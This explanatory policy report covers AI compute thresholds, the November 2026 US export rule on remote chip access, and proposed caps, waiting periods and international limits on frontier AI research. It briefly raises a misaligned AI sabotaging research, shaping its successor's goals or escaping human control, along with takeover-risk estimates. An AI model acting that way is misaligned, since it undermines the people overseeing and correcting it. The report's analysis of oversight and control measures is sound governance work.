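| What the rule counts | Student's total (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training and writing the text | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Both, plus the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

The European Commission uses the middle method, so the presumption of systemic risk would not apply to this student model. The last method would treat every student of a large teacher as a frontier model, even one that could only sort email. A better rule would require developers to name the teacher and test any student whose teacher was above the threshold. The test results would determine the developer's duties for that student.

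Repeated fine-tuning causes a similar problem. The EU's one-third limit on modifications is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the earlier example of a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵. Three companies could each modify that model in turn with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a rule measures each modification separately, none reaches the limit, though together they use almost as much compute as the original training. A running total that each company passes on with the model would prevent this. The authority could check the total at each sale or transfer, but a company that received a model without a total would have to estimate it.

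Compute used after training doesn't fit into such a total, because it depends on how long each user lets the model work on a problem. A developer can't know the figure before release, and it may vary widely between users of the same model. For this kind of compute, a rule could instead limit the computing power a company can access at any one time. The limit would apply whether the company used the chips for training or for running models.

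### The chip-export rule of November 2026

A recent American export rule measures computing power this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, released it on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule is meant to stop companies that can't buy advanced American chips from renting them abroad. Its official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

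Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* cites an estimate of 15,832 TPP for an Nvidia H100, so the threshold is about 758 H100s.

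At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could perform this many operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds):

760 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a fortieth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. The same chips would need about 385 days to reach 10²⁵ and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. To do so in 90 days, a developer would need about 3,250 chips for the EU threshold and 32,500 for the American one. Training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, could halve the training time without changing the cluster's TPP, because the doubled speed and halved bit length cancel out.

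Such a low threshold makes it hard to split a large order into small ones. A Chinese developer that wanted 32,500 H100s would need at least 43 separate suppliers to stay under it. Holland & Knight explain that data centres linked to work as a single pooled resource count as one. If the developer connected the 43 sites to train one model, they would probably count as one data centre.

### Who has to ask, and what happens if nobody answers

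The Commerce Department's export rule for advanced AI chips makes suppliers collect the evidence. An exporter must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre can't or won't answer, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The sale therefore stops if the data centre doesn't answer, whereas a developer that tells a regulator nothing usually carries on as before.

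The checks extend beyond the data centre's direct customer, because the rule also covers a company in a permitted country that rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to the information they now need about their customers' customers. The rule also applies if a data centre changes how it uses its chips after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this is so even if the current owner took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

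The rule also restricts a form of self-certification in chip manufacturing. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to presume that an advanced chip is subject to export controls unless an "approved" or "authorized" company attests otherwise (Arnold & Porter, *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies*, 2025). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, says this exception let manufacturers clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence, and that the new rule closes the route. Morrison Foerster says only that the rule narrows it, which fits the official text better. BIS has reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips, but other designers can still use some of them.

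The change immediately led the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung to begin pausing chip shipments to Chinese companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. Some of these chips are probably harmless. Designers in friendly countries also face disruption. Holland & Knight single out Israel, whose designers can no longer count as "authorized".

### Exemptions that leave a record

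Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. They don't need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but they must report these shipments every month. They can use the exemption without prior approval, but BIS learns from the reports who used it and can compare them with customs data. If SB 53 required similar reports from developers with too little revenue for its heavier duties, California would at least have a list of them.

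A report here relies on the location of a headquarters, so it is only as reliable as that information. Read literally, the exemption could cover a US-based subsidiary of a Chinese group, though the older controls on companies with Chinese parents would still apply.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that users see, is harder to check. Suppliers must report the customer, the computing power and the checks they made, and the customer must use the chips exclusively for such systems. But the same chips could also train a language model, and BIS would need logs of what they ran to prove a breach. According to ChinaTalk, the operator of the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, said a broad reading of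 the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". Katten says the rule's introduction seems to allow these systems only 90 days without a licence, which conflicts with the exemption in the rule itself.

### Will the Commerce Department enforce it?

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a third of the computing power China can use for frontier training, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. It calculates that each ten percentage points of rented computing power the rule blocks will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. How much the rule blocks depends on its scope, the share of licences BIS grants and the amount that leaks through intermediaries.

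Suppose the rule covers 95% of the rented computing power, BIS approves 20% of that, and 30% of the rest gets through anyway. The rule then stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 53%, which would mean a delay of five or six months. If a generous reading of the recommender exemption reduced coverage to 50%, the rule would stop 28%, and the delay would be about three months.

Leakage of that size is plausible. The government has confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk treats the case as evidence that intermediaries already supply Chinese firms. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

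BIS may not use its new powers much. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS (2026). ChinaTalk reports accusations that the Commerce Secretary had stalled action against chip diversion, and doubts that his department will enforce the rule now. BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year and will decide them case by case, without published criteria. However, it returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200 chips without acting on them.

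### Country caps under the AI Diffusion Rule

The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but nobody enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for about 20 close allies. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes a middle group of dozens of countries, including India, Poland and Israel, each with a cap on the total computing power it could import.

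Country caps are easier to enforce than limits on who uses the chips, because officials can count shipments without knowing anything about a data centre's customers. But caps restrict harmless buyers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that the quotas applied "regardless of use case or cluster size". The rule did have an exception for small orders, which allowed each recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

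The main way around a country's cap was to become an authorised user. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculate that one authorised company could import more than six times as much computing power as its whole country could without authorisation. American and allied companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. Authorised companies had to meet conditions and report to BIS, so the government would have known more about the largest users than about anyone else.

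The Diffusion Rule also contained a true compute threshold. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The leaked draft, described by Transformer, defined these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the new rule, BIS tracks who gets the computing power but no longer controls exports of the resulting model weights.

### Privacy, trade secrets and state power

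Cloud customers may object that such checks expose their work, though a customer's name, owners and chip-hours reveal fairly little about it. Proving what the customer did with the chips is more intrusive. If an exemption depends on use, as it does for recommender systems, an inspector may have to examine the software itself. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by basing exemptions on facts that inspectors can check without examining software.

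Developers also worry about trade secrets, because rivals could use the size and timing of a training run to estimate when the next model will arrive. A regulator can collect the exact figures in confidence and publish only the developer's name, the exemption it claimed and the reason. BIS already accepts confidential comments on its rules if the sender also provides a public version. Confidential files can still leak, so the regulator should collect no more than it needs.

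The danger of giving the state too much power is harder to answer, because an agency that knows who uses large amounts of compute and can cut off the supply could favour some companies and punish others. BIS has given critics reason to worry. It once advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS now appears to claim that authority without the new law. BIS also maintains that some rentals of computing capacity have been illegal since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as a surprise to the companies involved.

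High thresholds keep most companies out of such a system, and published criteria, deadlines and court appeals would make favouritism harder. Congress could also have one body collect the records and another decide on licences. The agency that grants exemptions would then be less able to overlook evidence that it had granted one on a false claim.

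## What enforceable caps and waiting periods have been proposed for frontier developers?

Most of the limits researchers proposed for frontier developers in 2026 restrict how much computing power a company may spend on making AI more capable, or how soon it may use a new model to help build the next one. They don't restrict the size of a training run. The target has shifted because AI now does a growing share of the research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. A cap on one large training run would barely limit this research. It would also miss the training of reward models, which Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining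 compute based AI policies* lists among the other uses of compute that make models more capable.

### Four options for slowing American developers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes four limits that the US government could impose. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, suggests starting with the first, which needs the least preparation, then adopting either the second or the third, with the fourth coming last.

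| Option | What it limits | Who checks | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute must serve outside customers or stand idle | Auditors or whistleblowers | Possibly safety research |
| Compute allocation | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors with employee-like access | Auditors may let researchers withhold some details |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors who review what the models do | Possibly testing, safety research and monitoring |
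| Risk ceiling | Each company's estimated existential risk, for example 1% a month | Several outside risk assessors | None stated, but the government could change the ceiling |

AI Futures Project mentions "harsh penalties" but doesn't say what they would be or how large. This omission is serious because a developer can gain more by escaping a cap than it would lose to even a large fine.

None of the four options lets an official excuse a particular company. The possible exceptions are for types of work, and the only case-by-case permission is an auditor's consent to keep some safety research confidential. The group considers this uniformity an advantage of the compute limits because a government couldn't use them to punish a company it disliked. A company might still bribe officials to ignore a breach, but a wrong compute figure is easier to prove than a biased judgement about risk.

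Even the full pause would allow a little progress, though no company could train a new frontier model during it. Companies could generate training data beforehand for later use, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply while it lasted.

### Telling research from customer service

An AI R&D compute cap limits the compute that a company may spend on research and development of more capable AI, so someone has to know what the company's chips are doing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job, recording such details as the user, the type of chip and the hours used. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. It would then publish the totals after an independent auditor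 had verified them. Their example shows a company before and after it shifts compute away from research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns don't quite add up to 100%. The cap that Larsen and Dean recommend is 15%, slightly stricter than the example.

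Auditors can't sort jobs by model, because the same model can write code for customers and for the company's own researchers. They have to check who asked for the work and where the result went. Otherwise, a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's newest model, record the job as customer work, and buy the data back. AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on customers' data. Larsen and Dean would instead record separately any customer work that later feeds into training.

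A company could also hide research by reporting the chips it uses as idle, because spare chips and new racks can be off for legitimate reasons. If the company in the example kept its reported research to the 15% cap but falsely reported another 7% of its chips as idle, it could do almost 50% more research than the cap allows.

Auditors also have to check that no compute is missing from the accounts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that waiting periods need this check as much as caps do, because a developer could run a restricted model on chips the auditor didn't know about. Under a waiting period, auditors must also check that the developer isn't using a rival's newest model for its own research. Auditors can't do any of this from outside the company. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out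 that training a successor looks the same from outside as answering customers' questions.

### What an exemption for safety research does

If safety research doesn't count toward the cap, developers have a reason to label capabilities research as safety research, and the two are as hard to tell apart here as under Anthropic's 14-day wait. Larsen and Dean therefore define capabilities research broadly, so that any work that makes models more capable counts toward the cap, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that the definition leaves many unclear cases, but consider the exact wording less important than preventing large capability gains from work outside the cap. Under this definition, some useful safety research has to compete with ordinary research for the same 15%.

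AI Futures Project prefers to make misuse of the exemption unprofitable. A company would have to publish the results of its safety research and the code, except for parts pre-approved for withholding, such as those that reveal a model's architecture. If the company used the exempt compute to make its models more capable, it would pay the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. Researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would make sure any advance in capabilities was made public.

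Publication also has a drawback, because researchers might avoid experiments on the company's best models, whose safety matters most, for fear of revealing how those models work. The group therefore suggests starting with only 5% of compute, a share small enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the rules work.

The group's own forecast shows how much this boundary matters. Its second option leaves 5% of compute for capabilities research after allocations to customers and safety research. The forecast assumes that side effects of the safety research advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The exemption would double the compute that effectively advances capabilities, even if four-fifths of the safety allocation did nothing to advance them.

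### How much a compute cap would slow developers

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would lead to a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI improves AI. They think a year probably isn't enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to set up a more durable regime.

Another estimate suggests that a year is plausible. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* puts the effect of a tenfold cut in research compute at about a sixfold slowdown in takeoff, the period of rapid improvement, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Its definition of research compute covers experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. A company that went from 64% to 15% would cut its research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts,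 takeoff would be about

4.3^(log₁₀ 6) ≈ 4.3^0.78 ≈ 3.1

times slower. A takeoff that would have lasted six months would then last about 18 and a half, roughly a year longer.

These estimates assume that progress depends heavily on the total compute available for research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes a similar assumption for a different measure, the length of tasks AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. But the model also rules out the case that most worries supporters of these caps, a software-only singularity in which AI keeps improving its own software without more chips.

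The best evidence on the other side comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which estimated how much compute was needed to develop 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because about half of the innovations would have been possible even under very strict limits. However, the requirements of the innovations that used significant resources doubled each year, so a cap may slow future progress more than it would have slowed past progress. Barnett's limits also apply to the development of a single innovation. A cap on a whole company restricts how many ideas it can test at once, including the many that fail, so it could constrain the company even if each successful idea needed little compute.

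A percentage cap also needs a defined base. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s at the end of 2026 and three million a year later. A cap of 15% of current compute would allow it to use 150,000 for capabilities research at first, then 450,000, so it could triple its research compute without a waiver. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests limiting research either to zero or to 10% of the company's compute spending as of the end of 2026. If chip prices stayed the same, the 10% limit would allow 100,000 in both years. A fixed amount is stricter and removes the incentive to buy more chips just to raise the limit.

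### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period on every frontier developer. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later frontier models, according to a passage from his November essay quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026). A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei presents the waiting period as a speed limit that would prevent "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

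The passage rightly gives the agency power to extend the wait but none to shorten it for one company. Safety research is implicitly exempt, since the ban covers only work that improves capabilities. The passage sets no penalty and doesn't say who would decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable. If the developer decided, it could release ten small updates instead of one large one and might never have to wait.

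To check compliance, Amodei would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. He would also give the government power, under a defined administrative process, to block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He thinks federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would delay two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so automates AI research completely. The second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

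| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

A waiting period delays the first milestone by about its own length. It delays the second by about twice its length if it lasts 14 days, and by somewhat less than twice if it is longer. Häggström's figure of 84 days for six 14-day waits is three times the four-week delay in the table. Part of the difference is probably that the company continues its research with older models during a wait, so it loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided.

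The 60-to-90-day estimate generously assumes that the law would take effect in January 2027, the month after Lifland wrote, and that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement, not just to significantly more capable models. The 14-day estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps to its wait throughout takeoff. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland describes the results for the legal waiting period as highly uncertain.

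The underlying forecasts have also changed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point was lower. The estimated delay from a waiting period, which is the difference between forecasts with and without one, may be more reliable than either forecast date. But if the forecasting model is wrong about how much new AI models speed up research, its estimate of the delay will be wrong too.

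Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training its next model has much less effect in Lifland's model than the 14 days, though it seemed a bigger sacrifice. Lifland puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days and suspects that this is a slight underestimate. Research continued during the six weeks, so Anthropic's next model can start from better algorithms. Lifland warns that this buildup of unused improvements, a "software overhang", could cause a burst of progress when training resumes. Other developers could also steal the improvements in the meantime.

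### Longer waits

The members of the AI Futures Project want a longer wait than Amodei does. *How to pace the US frontier* proposed about nine months, and Westover suggests either six months or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. Such a ban would become stricter over time without amendment, because the permitted models would fall further behind the frontier each month.

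According to AI Futures Project, a waiting period slows progress less than a compute cap at first and more at high levels of capability. If AI contributes little to research, the wait has little effect on progress, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose it. It also delays when a misaligned AI could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, giving outsiders time to respond.

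Any such requirement would need to become law, and President Trump would probably veto it. According to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an AI bill could get 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if all of them supported the bill, they would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives. Supporters might win those votes by weakening the bill, for example by adding the exceptions that would most undermine a cap.

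### Limits based on risk

Compute caps and waiting periods slow harmless research along with dangerous research. The fourth option in *How to pace the US frontier* avoids this by limiting risk instead. Several outside assessors would estimate the existential risk that each company will create over a coming period, and the company could proceed if the weighted average of their estimates stayed below a ceiling. Companies would then have a reason to adopt safer but less efficient designs, which a compute cap doesn't reward.

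The proposed ceiling of 1% a month comes from an example with three frontier companies. The group assumes that full-speed progress from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40%. If each of three companies creates a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total is

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

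But a regime that slowed companies down would last longer than 18 months. If it lasted 30 months, the same monthly ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60%, so an assessor would have to lower the ceiling as the timetable grew. The group expects the ceiling to allow more risk in some months than in others. It also concedes that even 1% is enormously high by the standards of aviation.

Under safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must stop development until it has addressed their concerns. When the AI Futures Project published the four options, it called this one its best guess at the ideal regime but said it needed more preparation. In November, Westover argued against relying on a similar approach for now.

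Westover's strongest objection is that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Approval could then become a waiver in practice, because auditors could officially clear a model that nobody had shown to be safe.

He also thinks the approach would stop companies too late. Thieves could steal a method for building a dangerous model before anyone asked permission to deploy it. And a developer that promises to stop at some future level of danger gives its rivals less reassurance than one that slows down today.

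These objections seem right for the near term, but they don't make compute caps a good permanent rule. A company with excellent safeguards faces the same cap as a careless one. If an assessor could reliably tell them apart, it would make sense to let the careful company use more compute. Westover agrees that risk assessment should inform the pace of progress and wants researchers to develop it while simpler limits are in force.

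### Reallocation after a threshold

A report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes waiting to impose limits until the danger is clearer. It recommends specifying which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them in advance. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing applications, researching safety, or making society more resilient to AI.

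The report proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, draft these thresholds in consultation with AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. CAISI's guidelines would cover the level of human oversight that automated research requires, the division of resources between capabilities and safety, and "if-then" commitments that tie a response to a level of risk or capability. They would also describe how to move researchers and compute without making the companies commercially unviable. The report says CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do this work.

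The plan is deliberately weak as a cap. It doesn't specify a threshold, and crossing the threshold would only trigger "consideration" of efforts to move resources. The report explicitly doesn't recommend that the government or companies commit to any particular guidelines now. A developer therefore needs no waiver, because once the threshold has been crossed, it can still try to persuade the government not to act.

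IFP is cautious because it considers the evidence for rapid acceleration real but incomplete, and fears that a hasty response to a crisis, such as a ban on new data centres, could be worse. It also wants to avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse. Planning in advance would help even if the plan were voluntary. But if capabilities began to jump every few weeks, a government that still had to decide whether to act might lose most of the time the threshold was meant to provide. Congress could keep IFP's thresholds and make reallocation automatic for, say, 90 days while officials decided what to do next.

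### Licences and liability

Licensing is an older approach. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a model bill, never enacted, that would have required developers of the most powerful systems to get a permit from a new federal agency. Developers of narrow systems such as self-driving cars could have used a fast track, with a short form instead of the full application.

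The fast track would have spared some harmless models the full procedure, but it would have worked as a waiver because the agency had to accept the developer's description of its system. The fast track's safety would have depended on how closely the agency checked that description and whether it could withdraw the exemption if the developer later used the system for other purposes. A short form leaves little room for evidence, so such a procedure needs later inspections.

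The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, proposes relying partly on liability. Developers of the most capable, general and autonomous systems would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Systems below a stated level of compute would have a safe harbour from strict liability. Courts would enforce the rule through lawsuits, with damages as the sanction. No official could waive it for a favoured company, but a developer might use distillation to stay in the safe harbour.

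Liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can pay. If a company has $100 billion in assets and its model causes $1 trillion in damage, the victims can't recover most of their losses, and a company that expected this would take too little care. Liability also couldn't be enforced after human extinction, because no one would be alive to bring a claim.

Safe harbours for companies that comply with a regulation are more dangerous than those for small models. Weil and colleagues call limits on ordinary liability "a risky bet" while the size of AI risks is uncertain and nobody has identified reliable safeguards. In a passage Zvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei agrees that obeying an AI law shouldn't by itself protect a company from being sued. If it did, an official who granted a company a waiver from a cap might also shield it from paying for the resulting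 harm.

### An international cap

Domestic limits can't bind foreign developers. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk of superintelligence very small, longer than the American lead over China allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, propose a hard cap on training compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring. Owners would have to keep clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s in monitored facilities.

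These numbers fit together. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

A group would therefore find it hard to break the cap with a single unmonitored cluster that stayed below the limit, though such a cluster could reach 10²² FLOP in under three weeks.

An international technical body under an executive council would administer the agreement. The body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even if they involved training runs above the cap. The council's members would represent governments with an interest in exemptions for their own companies. Governments could respond to a breach with sanctions and, as a last resort, force. These are far stronger deterrents than a fine, but governments would probably hesitate to use them over a disputed exemption.

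The AI Futures Project's alternative, Plan A, is a joint pause by the United States and China. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes it as a pause of a couple of years and compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The AI Futures Project warns that countries would keep accumulating chips during the pause, so if the deal collapsed, their sudden return to research could cause a faster takeoff than if they had never paused. The plan therefore includes a threat to destroy compute if the agreement fails.

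### The argument that China requires an escape clause

Opponents of domestic caps argue that China would continue while American companies waited. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Amodei says democracies can slow down, but by no more than their companies' lead over authoritarian states, in a passage quoted by Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

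If that is right, a cap without an escape clause could do harm, because the United States might have to obey it while losing its lead. Even supporters of strict limits accept some version of this. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, and says the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The project's proposed risk ceiling could also rise if China accelerated. But it doesn't say who would make that judgment or on what evidence. Anthropic's "significant lead" clause has the same gap on a smaller scale.

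Qian shows why an official who can lift a cap whenever China seems too close could find a reason to do so at almost any time. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, none had a clear answer. Many people have also described China as catching up even while evaluations consistently showed its models behind.

In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputed the assumption that China would continue at about the same speed. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow the Americans closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods others have proven, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. If American progress slowed, they would have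 less to copy.

The difference in compute also makes the lead harder to lose. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese rivals, which alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. An American company that cut its research compute from 64% to 15% of its total would lose about two doublings, or seven months of its lead. It would still have almost four times as much research compute as a Chinese rival that devoted 64% to research. This rough calculation fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not end it.

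Delays in public release would be even safer for the American lead. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back their models for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to learn from. But companies could still use the unreleased models for their own research, so a delay wouldn't slow self-improvement.

The estimates depend mainly on publicly released models, but American companies often keep their best models private for months, so ChinaTalk thinks the true lead may be about two months longer. Anthropic says its new defences have reduced the data that others harvest from its models by 90 to 99%. If those defences last, the lead should grow anyway, but slowing American development would do less to slow China. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter export controls and the crackdown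 on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months. A Chinese group that stole an American company's best model would close the gap at once, whether or not the company had slowed down.

A narrow escape clause could account for these uncertainties. Congress might, for example, suspend a cap for 60 days if CAISI published a finding that the best Chinese models were less than three months behind on several independent tests. CAISI would have to publish a new finding for each renewal. The suspension would apply to every developer, so no company could use it to gain an advantage over its American rivals. CAISI would also have to rule out stolen weights as the cause of the narrow gap, because a stronger American model trained with the same poor security could also be stolen.
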